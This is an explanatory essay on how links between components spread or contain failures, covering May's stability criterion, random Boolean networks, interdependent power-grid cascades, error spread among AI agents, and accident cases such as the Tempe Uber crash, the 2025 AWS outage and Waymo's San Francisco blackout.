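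Contracts could have exposed some of the problems described above. A cruise control whose contract assumes that nothing else operates the brakes clearly does not belong in a car with emergency braking. Contracts help less when a component relies on behaviour that nobody has written down. If the planner relies on the detector's constant one-metre error, but the contract requires only that the error be no more than a metre, the erratic new detector meets the contract and still makes the van drive worse.

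Contracts that depend on each other need particular care. Suppose the tracker guarantees accurate speeds as long as the van stays below 30 kilometres an hour, and the planner guarantees to stay below 30 as long as the tracker's speeds are accurate. Both contracts may be true, but if the van rolls down a hill at 35, neither guarantee applies. The engineers also have to show that the van starts below 30 and that nothing else can push it above that speed.

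A contract is harder to write for a learned component. No one can prove that the detector reports every pedestrian, because no one can define a pedestrian exactly in pixels. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak told a workshop at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that formal proofs work for some parts of autonomous systems but are limited, and that tests must cover combinations and sequences of inputs.

Engineers can use a statistical guarantee instead. Suppose five components form a chain, and each breaks its guarantee on at most 0.1% of trips when its assumptions hold. Then all five will meet their guarantees on at least 99.5% of trips, whether or not their failures are independent. But the 0.1% must hold for the trips the assembled van actually makes, and the other components partly determine what those trips are like. For example, a planner that drives closer to parked cars changes the images the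 detector receives.

Another difficulty for contracts is Héder's point that software can steer a car somewhere that damages the hardware running it. He sees this as a general problem of layered systems, in which a higher layer can destroy the conditions it needs to work.

Héder's simplest example is a computer made of DNA that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Its strategy is sound as long as the chemistry works. If the chemicals deteriorate, nothing in the strategy can show whether an answer is still right, and certain inputs could break down the chemical system. He then imagines a similar computer controlling a vehicle and choosing a route into acidic surroundings, which ruin the computer.

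The van could do something similar on a flooded street. Its planner might correctly choose the shortest clear route, but that route leads through water deep enough to reach the electronics. A proof about the planner would typically assume the computer stays the same and would not mention water. Héder notes that a higher layer may not even have a language for describing the layers below it.

Engineers can add a rule against driving through water once they have thought of it, and computers can check for some kinds of damage, though these checks are fallible. Contracts are still useful, since a van with verified brakes and a rule about floods is safer than one with neither. But every contract leaves some assumptions unstated, and the van's own actions can make those assumptions false.

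## When connections spread a small disturbance through the whole system

Contracts between components limit what can go wrong, but once an assumption fails, engineers need to know whether the trouble will stay where it started. They cannot tell this by counting joint states. Researchers have studied the question in simplified models of ecosystems, genes, power grids and teams of AI agents, and in each the outcome changes at a threshold level of connection. As in an epidemic, a disturbance dies out if each change causes, on average, less than one further change, and grows if it causes more than one.

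### Random links between many variables

In 1970, Gardner and Ashby published computer studies in which systems of 4, 7 and 10 randomly linked variables became unstable once they had enough links. This suggested the opposite of what many ecologists had thought in the 1950s and 1960s, that food webs with more species and more links were more stable. In 1972, Robert May worked out the point at which large systems become unstable.

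May considered a system at rest, such as an ecosystem in which every population is constant. The system is stable if it returns to rest after any small disturbance. Let xᵢ be the distance of variable i from its resting value. Close to rest, it changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The term −xᵢ means that each variable would return to rest if it were alone, and aᵢⱼ is how strongly variable j pushes variable i. May chose the pushes at random. In the description in *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities*, aᵢⱼ is zero with probability 1 − C and otherwise comes from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ². When the number of variables, S, is large, the system is almost surely stable if

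σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. C, the connectance, is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with a variable's own pull back to rest.

The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. Each variable receives pushes from about SC others, some up and some down, so the pushes typically add up to about σ√(SC) rather than σSC. If this total is weaker than the pull back to rest, disturbances fade.

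A system of 20 variables with σ = 0.4 is stable if C is 0.1, because each variable is affected by about two others and σ√(SC) is 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57. If C is 0.5, each variable is affected by about ten others, σ√(SC) is 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26, and the system is unstable. It becomes unstable when C rises above about 0.31. The formula is exact only for very large systems, but May found that it agreed with Gardner and Ashby's results to within 30% even for four variables.

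A system with four times as many links is equally stable if each link is half as strong. This complicates the claim that interconnection is destabilising, because a system with many weak links may be safer than one with a few strong ones.

The bigger problem in applying May's result to machines is that engineers do not link components at random. To show how much the arrangement matters, May used Gardner and Ashby's figures to compare communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links. Practically none were stable when the links were placed at random, but 35% were stable when the species formed three separate groups of four with the same number of links on average. This fits Simon's argument for systems made of nearly independent groups.

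The direction of the pushes matters too. Suppose two components push each other with strength 2, twice the pull back to rest:

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x

If both start at 1, both rise, and the disturbance grows without limit. If we reverse one push, so that dy/dt = −y − 2x, the two cross terms in the rate of change of x² + y² cancel, leaving −2(x² + y²). Every disturbance then shrinks, even though the links are as numerous and as strong as before. The van's motor controller works like the second system, because excess speed increases the braking and braking reduces the speed. Feedback like this can still cause trouble if it acts too late, as when someone adjusts a shower with a long pipe.

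### Random networks of switches

May's equation describes small disturbances to quantities that vary smoothly, but many components switch abruptly from one state to another. The biologist Stuart Kauffman modelled genes this way in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). Each gene is a switch that is either on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from the current states of K other genes, chosen at random. All the genes update together. Kauffman's results suggested that these random Boolean networks are very orderly and stable when K is two or three.

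Suppose two copies of a network differ in one switch. If each switch has K inputs, then on average K other switches read the one that differs, and each of them looks up a different entry in its rule in each copy. If every entry was set by a fair coin toss, the two entries differ half the time, so the single change leads on average to K/2 changes at the next step. A small disturbance therefore halves at every step when K is 1 and doubles when K is 4, and the threshold between shrinking and growing is K = 2.

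Derrida and Pomeau (1986), in *Random Networks of Automata*, extended this reasoning to larger disturbances. If a share x of the switches differs between the two copies, a given switch reads only unchanged inputs with probability (1 − x)ᴷ. Otherwise it has an even chance of differing at the next step, so the new share is

[1 − (1 − x)ᴷ]/2

The share of switches that differ grows to about 38% for K = 3. For K = 5, it reaches about 48%, nearly the 50% expected for two unrelated networks.

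To simplify the problem, the calculation redraws all the links and rules at every step, whereas Kauffman's networks keep theirs. Derrida and Pomeau therefore compared its predictions with earlier simulations, which had measured the share of a network's state that still changed from one step to the next after 24 steps. This share was 0.37 for K = 3 and 0.485 for K = 5, close to the predictions, but for K = 2 it was 0.113, where the formula gives zero. *When correlations matter* (2008) later found that the threshold for very small disturbances differs systematically from the predicted one, even in large networks.

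The coin toss that sets each entry in a rule matters more for engineered systems. If each switch has K inputs and each entry is "on" with probability p, one change leads on average to 2Kp(1 − p) further changes. With five inputs and fair rules (p = 0.5), that average is 2.5. If 90% of the entries are "on", it falls to 0.9 and the disturbance dies out, although the wiring is the same.

People also write rules in which some inputs overrule others. The van's planner might brake if somebody presses the emergency button, otherwise if a pedestrian is in the lane, and otherwise if the remote staff tell it to. While the button is down, the other inputs have no effect. Mathematicians call such a rule nested canalizing. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) reports that in a network made entirely of randomly chosen nested canalizing rules, a change leads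 on average to exactly one change at the next step, however many inputs the rules have. The paper also describes a more accurate version of the threshold that weights each input by how much it influences the result.

Real genes seem to follow such rules. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues, 2024) examined 122 published models of gene networks and found that 94.4% of about 5,100 rules were nested canalizing. However, experts wrote these rules by hand, and Kadelka warns that some researchers assume nested canalizing rules when they build a model, which would inflate the figure.

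Redundancy can also stop a change from spreading. Suppose the van has three speed sensors and the controller uses the middle reading. As long as two sensors agree, a fault in the third has no effect. The two extra inputs make the controller steadier, so judging its stability by K, the number of inputs, would give the wrong answer.

### Failures that pass between two networks

A power station may need a computer network to control it, while the computers need electricity from the station. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this mutual dependence, with a 2003 blackout in Italy as its motivating example.

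Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B and the reverse, so if either fails, both do. Within each network, a node works only if it still has a path to the largest connected cluster. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some randomly chosen nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The failures cut other nodes in A off from the main cluster, so those nodes and their partners fail too.
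3. The new gaps in B cut off more nodes there, which brings down more of A.
4. The process repeats until no further nodes fail.

Suppose that links within each network are random and each node has k links on average. A large cluster survives in a single network as long as more than 1/k of the nodes remain after the initial failures. In two dependent networks, more than 2.4554/k must remain. If k is 4, a single network breaks up only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the dependent pair breaks up after losing about 39%.

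The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas a single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as it loses nodes. In the dependent pair with k = 4, about 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold, but practically none do with slightly more initial damage. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies this abrupt collapse as the main sign of the extra vulnerability that dependence brings.

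Buldyrev and colleagues write that the failure of a very small fraction of nodes can fragment the whole system. Whether it does depends heavily on k, the average number of links each node has within its own network. If k is 2.5, losing less than 2% of the nodes is enough, because the networks barely have enough links to hold together. If k is 10, it takes about 75%. More links within each network therefore make the pair harder to break, while the dependency links between the networks make it easier to break. The claim that "interconnection causes collapse" is too broad because it covers both kinds of link.

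The model also leaves out the purpose of the links between the networks. Grid operators connect computers to power stations so that they can measure the flow of electricity and correct problems. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested whether including this purpose changes the conclusion. Using data on the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, they connected a varying share of the nodes to a simulated communication network. In one model, as in Buldyrev's, failures spread along links. In three others, electricity rerouted according to the laws of physics when a line failed, which could overload other lines. These models also included a control centre that could reduce supply or demand wherever it still had a connection.

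These three models differed in how failures crossed between the networks:

| Model of the grid | What happens when one network fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication nodes keep running on batteries | The grid becomes more robust |
| Non-ideal | A communication node may fail if its area loses power | The grid becomes more robust |
| Vulnerable | A failed communication node shuts down its power node at once | The grid becomes less robust |

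In the model without physics, the grid did best with no connections. In the ideal and non-ideal models, it did best when every node had a connection, because the control centre could stop overloads from spreading. Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable design as unrealistic because it departs from industry standards, but they include it to show that badly designed links can do harm.

They also found that damage to the power grid alone had more gradual effects in the physical model than in a simple model of contagion, so some of the sharpness of these thresholds may come from the simplifications. But the physical model made the isolated Polish grid look much more fragile, partly because an overload can bring down a line hundreds of miles from the original fault.

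Other links help up to a point and then do harm. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies two linked networks in which an overloaded node sheds its load onto its neighbours, which may then overload too. In simulations, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the extra load. With still more links, large cascades became more common again, because the other network could send its own load back and the extra capacity let more load build up in total.

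Brummitt and colleagues found that when links between two networks protect each one from its own large cascades, they can also make the largest cascades across both networks bigger. The links also make small cascades more frequent. An operator who counted only the disturbances on her own grid could consider the links a success while they increased the risk of a blackout across both networks.

All these results come from simulations or equations. Korkali's and Brummitt's results differ on whether an intermediate number of links is best, but in both, adding links between networks does not always make collapse more likely.

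### False statements passed between AI agents

AI agents that work together read one another's messages, so one agent's mistake can become a premise for the rest. For example, one agent might report the wrong version of a software library, and another might write code for that version. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted an epidemic model to the spread of such errors in *From Spark to Fire*. They followed one false statement and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output asserted or depended on it.

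Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the statement at round t. Each round, an agent drops it with probability δ, through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks. Each agent it reads that has adopted the statement persuades it with probability β. The chance that agent j does not persuade it is 1 − βsⱼ(t), and if these attempts are independent, the chance that nobody does is the product of these terms. This gives

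sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product covers the agents that i reads. While all the probabilities are small, 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1 and the last bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ(t). The equation then simplifies to

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t)

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. These ones and zeros form a table, A, of who reads whom. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which repeatedly multiplying by A makes a pattern grow in the long run. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) is simply that number. The growth factor per round is therefore 1 − δ + βρ(A), and a small error grows at first when

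βρ(A) > δ

Suppose five agents have β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25. If they form a ring and each reads the agent on either side, ρ is 2 and βρ is 0.2, which is below δ. The growth factor is 0.95, so a small chance of error halves roughly every 14 rounds. If all five read one another, ρ is 4, βρ is 0.4 and the growth factor is 1.15, so the chance of error doubles about every five rounds at first. Growth then slows because agents that have already adopted the statement cannot adopt it again. In the full equation, each agent's chance of holding the false belief levels off at about 34%.

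Better checking could have the same effect as removing links. If the fully connected agents dropped the false statement with probability 0.45 instead of 0.25, the statement would die out even though every agent still read all the others.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to experiments with five agents over five rounds, running 20 trials for each of four patterns of links. They gave one agent a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it. The fitted curves closely followed the average spread in all four patterns:

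| Pattern of links | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with a hub that exchanges messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | Varies with the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A one-way chain has no loops, so ρ is zero and βρ can never exceed δ, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The criterion concerns whether an error keeps growing as it circulates, but an error can affect nearly every agent in a single pass. A value of ρ below the threshold therefore does not guarantee safety for a team that hands work from one agent to the next and then stops.

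The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. For each pattern, the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four averages, so they did not test whether a model fitted to one pattern could predict another. The fitted β suggests that it might not, because β should be about the same in every pattern if it described only how easily an agent is persuaded. Instead, it falls from 0.67 in the star to 0.37 when everyone reads everyone, perhaps because agents pay less attention to each message when they receive more. Because β fell, doubling ρ from 2 to 4 raised βρ by only about 10%, from 1.34 to 1.48.

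A meaningless codeword makes it easy to trace who read whom, but agents have no reason to doubt it. An agent might notice that a false statement contradicts something else it has read, but the equation leaves this out. Each extra message can lead an agent to accept the error but can never help correct it, because δ does not depend on what the agent reads. More links can therefore never reduce the spread in this model, for much the same reason that connections could only do harm in the grid model without a control centre. Experiments are needed to find out whether reading more colleagues helps real agents catch mistakes.

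### Instability and unpredictability

A system that collapses after a small fault is unstable, but its behaviour may be easy to forecast. In Buldyrev's model with k = 4, two large networks will almost certainly survive if 20% of the nodes fail, and almost certainly collapse if 50% do. The result is uncertain only when the initial damage is close to 39%. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows that the width of this uncertain range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes. A system a hundred times larger has a range a tenth as wide, so it is more predictable in this respect.

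Forecasting is hard near the threshold. A slight error in estimating the damage can turn a forecast of survival into one of collapse. The cascade also takes more steps there than elsewhere, so an operator watching its slow middle stages might think the system was recovering.

Much the same is true of the agents. In the fitted star, anyone could have predicted that all five would soon repeat the codeword. The imaginary team with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25 is harder to predict. If one agent starts with the false statement and all five read one another, the number of agents repeating it grows on average. But in the first round there is a 25% chance that the first agent drops it and a 66% chance that none of the others adopts it. If these events are independent, the error disappears in the first round in about one run in six, and no one can predict which runs from an equation for the average.

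May's criterion shows that an unstable system will leave its resting state, but not what happens next, because his equation holds only close to that state. The system might settle somewhere else, swing back and forth or break down.

Random Boolean networks offer the best support for the claim that links make behaviour harder to predict. Above the threshold, a forecaster who is wrong about one switch will often soon be wrong about many. However, errors can also grow without links, as they do under the population rule x → 4x(1 − x). In a network with three inputs per switch, the forecaster can still predict what share of the predictions will be wrong, which is about 38%.

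To forecast with any of these thresholds, engineers have to estimate how strong the links are under the conditions that matter. For the van's radio link, those conditions include windy evenings as well as calm afternoons.

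## Accidents caused by interaction between components

The thresholds at which disturbances spread come mostly from equations and simulations, so accident reports are a better guide to what happens in practice. An interaction failure arises from a combination of components or conditions, none of which would have caused it alone. Since the 1980s, sociologists and safety engineers have disagreed about whether good design and management can prevent such failures.

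### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979, the main water pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the valves on the pumps' pipes closed. A relief valve on the reactor opened to release pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency water because the reactor seemed too full, and about half of the core melted.

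In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents like this are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, according to Perrow's definition as quoted in *when accidents are normal*, components can affect each other outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone designed them to. The people running the system may not see these effects or understand them in time. By tight coupling, Perrow means that there is no slack between components.

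Perrow thought that a system had to be both complex and tightly coupled to be prone to such accidents. A university is complex, but a problem in one department may take a term to affect another. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand well how its parts affect each other. A nuclear power station has both properties, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects can spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident or a "normal" accident, because it follows from the system's structure. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

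Like the counting argument, Perrow's theory relies on the fact that nobody can check every combination in advance. Perrow added that the usual remedies don't work. Soule (2020) explains that better management fails because tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience to procedures, but complexity requires people on the spot to improvise.

Backup equipment adds its own parts and links. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* (Collins) reports that Perrow concluded people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

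### Leveson's alternative

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. It criticizes Perrow's definition of an accident for assuming that something has failed. Its example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs produced a brief, false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they might. The software, as specified, would then have treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

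Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, therefore separates reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and it depends on how the components work together. The lander was unsafe because of how its reliable parts interacted.

In her theory, accidents come from inadequate control over interactions. Designers begin with a constraint that the whole system must satisfy, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then decide which people, programs or organisations will enforce it, and what information each needs. An accident can happen because nobody set the right constraint, because two controllers gave conflicting commands, or because a controller's model of the system was wrong. The lander is an example of the last cause, since its software registered a landing that had not happened.

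Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, and that backups can make things worse. But they think he was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, backups. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the design, add slack or install an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a door.

Engineers can take these measures without predicting each accident. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed everything that might sink it. However, loosening a tightly coupled design often makes it less efficient.

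### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

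| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her about 350 feet ahead. The car was travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected her. The software predicted that she would stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | The prediction alternated between staying still and moving along the next lane. |
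| 2.6 | Bicycle | The software again predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and it was too late to steer around her. A one-second delay in braking began. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually. |
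| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator took the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, and the NTSB found no mechanical fault that could have affected the car's performance. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the part that predicted her path ignored her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Uber had designed the software to work this way, and the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

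Uber's engineers also delayed braking deliberately, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for hard braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It gave no warning when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

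The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The link from the classifier to the path prediction was a major cause of the crash, but the lack of a link between Uber's system and the Volvo's own emergency braking also contributed. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. IEE's engineers had handled similar conflicts with priority rules. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's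 movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. The company trained operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them regularly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even 50,000 independent trips without a fatal crash would show only, with 95% confidence, that the fatal crash rate was below about one in 17,000 trips.

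The crash fits Perrow's theory only in part. Several weaknesses combined within seconds, but the hazard was familiar, and two of the components, the classifier and the operator, individually performed badly. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version included several changes, so the simulation does not show which one would have been enough.

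### The AWS outage

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computers and storage. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services in northern Virginia failed for more than 14 hours. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online (2025).

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, writes lists of the addresses in use, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, publish them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong between two of the copies:

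1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the published one and began to publish it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a faster Enactor published one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached the database's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. It did not repeat the check.
4. The fast Enactor then deleted all the very old lists, including the one that had just gone into use.
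5. The main entry was now empty, and the deletion left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from publishing a new list.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Both Enactors followed their procedures, but the procedures were flawed. AWS ran three Enactors so that the service could survive the loss of one, but the race could not have happened with only one. This supports Perrow's warning about backups, although relying on a single Enactor would have had its own risks.

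| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | New connections to the database began to fail |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers traced the fault to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restored the addresses |
| 4:14 am | Engineers began restarting the overloaded program that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 am | Customers could start new virtual computers again, but many requests still failed |
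| 5:30 am | Load balancers, which share traffic among computers, began to produce connection errors |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switched off a safety mechanism that was removing healthy load balancers |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual computers were starting normally |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ended |

The original fault lasted less than three hours, but its effects lasted nearly twelve hours more. The program that manages the servers needed the database to check in with each one every few minutes. It could not do this during the outage, so its agreements with the servers expired. When the database came back, the program started renewing them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

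The delays then spread to network settings, which arrived after new virtual computers had started, so automatic health checks failed even on working equipment. The checks repeatedly took this equipment out of service and put it back, which overloaded the checking system and caused a safety mechanism to remove more capacity.

The failure did not spread to some loosely coupled parts. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, because the failed services were needed only to start or change one. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies.

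AWS's engineers had not foreseen this sequence, but they had reason to expect that a database fault would spread. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a 2015 failure of DynamoDB that also affected other services. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an outage in the same region four years before this one had also begun with DNS errors.

AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass the system that held account details if that system failed to respond, but had not prepared for it to respond with invalid data. When that happened during the outage, the site locked out legitimate users.

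### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were off, a few of them in the middle. The company's account, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), gives no clock times, so the timeline is less detailed than for the other two cases:

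- **20 December:** The traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests from the cars for confirmation that it was safe to proceed built up faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars blocked streets while they waited. The city urged people to stay at home. Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to park.
- **21 December:** Most customers had power again by midday, according to TechSpot's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.
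- **22 December:** Waymo's cars were back in service by the afternoon.
- **23 December:** Waymo published its explanation, a date given in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

Waymo reports no fault in its cars during the city's power outage. The cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the company intended, and occasionally sent requests for confirmation as a precaution. The problem was in the connection between the cars and the people or systems that answered these requests.

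Suppose Waymo could answer 40 requests from its cars each minute. If ten arrived each minute, the cars would hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog would grow by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait five minutes. Each request would delay those after it, so cars that barely affect each other on an ordinary day would become coupled through the queue. A test with a single car would not reveal this.

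Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale. It also planned to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, which would make them less dependent on confirmation requests but add another data link.

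Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the company has an interest in stressing the size of the power cut. It has not published the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of cars that stopped, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the congestion the backlog caused. Leveson's theory fits the case better than Perrow's, because each request was reasonable by itself and nothing limited the total. Perrow's theory fits poorly because, although the cars and the queue were tightly coupled once the power failed, their interaction was easy to understand.

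### Explained but not predicted

The NTSB and the two companies explained all three events in detail, but nobody is known to have predicted any of them. Prediction is harder because it requires picking out one sequence in advance from a huge number of possible ones, whereas an investigator has to explain only the sequence that happened, and the systems' records usually show most of it.

Someone could still have foreseen these events. Uber could have had someone push a bicycle across a test track at night. Waymo could have estimated how many requests its cars would send if a third of the city lost power. The race between the Enactors was harder to find, but programs called model checkers can search through the possible orders of events in a design. Chris Newcombe and colleagues at AWS reported in 2015 that a model checker had found a flaw in DynamoDB that took 35 steps to appear.

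In fairness to Perrow, these checks are easy to suggest now. Before the events, each would have been one of thousands of possible checks, and the engineers had limited time. His theory is also compatible with the repairs that followed. They make the same accident less likely, but he argues that another combination will eventually cause a different one.

### Organisations with few accidents

The main evidence against Perrow comes from organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied several of these, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and colleagues later described what such organisations have in common. Staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from mistakes. In a crisis,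 the person who knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank. Leveson and colleagues give the example of aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

Accidents caused by interaction between components still happen in commercial aviation, but they are very rare. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39. Airliners gained a great deal of software over the same period. The recent figure includes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

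Dulac and colleagues dispute that the organisations in these studies were complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they affect each other and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. On this view, its safety record supports Perrow's diagnosis, because designers made the system safe by loosening its coupling. According to Collins, Perrow thought aviation had done this to some extent. Looser coupling explains the safety of air traffic control better than that of the aircraft, because an airliner's engines, sensors and software must work together quickly throughout the flight.

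The studies also have a selection problem, because researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for shared habits, but organisations with bad records may have the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations had unusual advantages, such as stable technology and, in peacetime, few goals that conflicted with safety. An aircraft carrier on exercise can cancel flights in bad weather, but a company with a deadline is under more pressure to carry on. Carriers may also not be especially safe, since Dulac and colleagues say landing on one has a relatively high accident rate.

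SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to keep its submarines from flooding, comes closer to showing that control can work in a system that is dangerous by nature. Leveson and colleagues reported in 2009 that no submarine had been lost because of a defective hull in the programme's 45 years. But other organisations may find SUBSAFE hard to copy, because it concentrates on one hazard and has a navy's budget and discipline.

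Perrow replied to his critics in 2009, in a comment on an article by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009). They summarise his view that normal accidents come from characteristics inherent in a system and are inevitable whether or not its staff follow high-reliability practices. Such practices might still prevent many other accidents. If so, a low accident rate is evidence against his theory only if it is lower than the theory allows.

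### Why the theory is hard to test

The theory does not specify how often accidents should occur. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. The same is true of a simple system with the same annual risk. To be testable, the theory has to predict that complex, tightly coupled systems have more interaction failures than comparable systems without those properties.

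Comparing whole industries doesn't settle this. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow counts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has a long history of deaths. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which he ranks low. This example is weaker because he analysed the chemical industry separately as a source of normal accidents.

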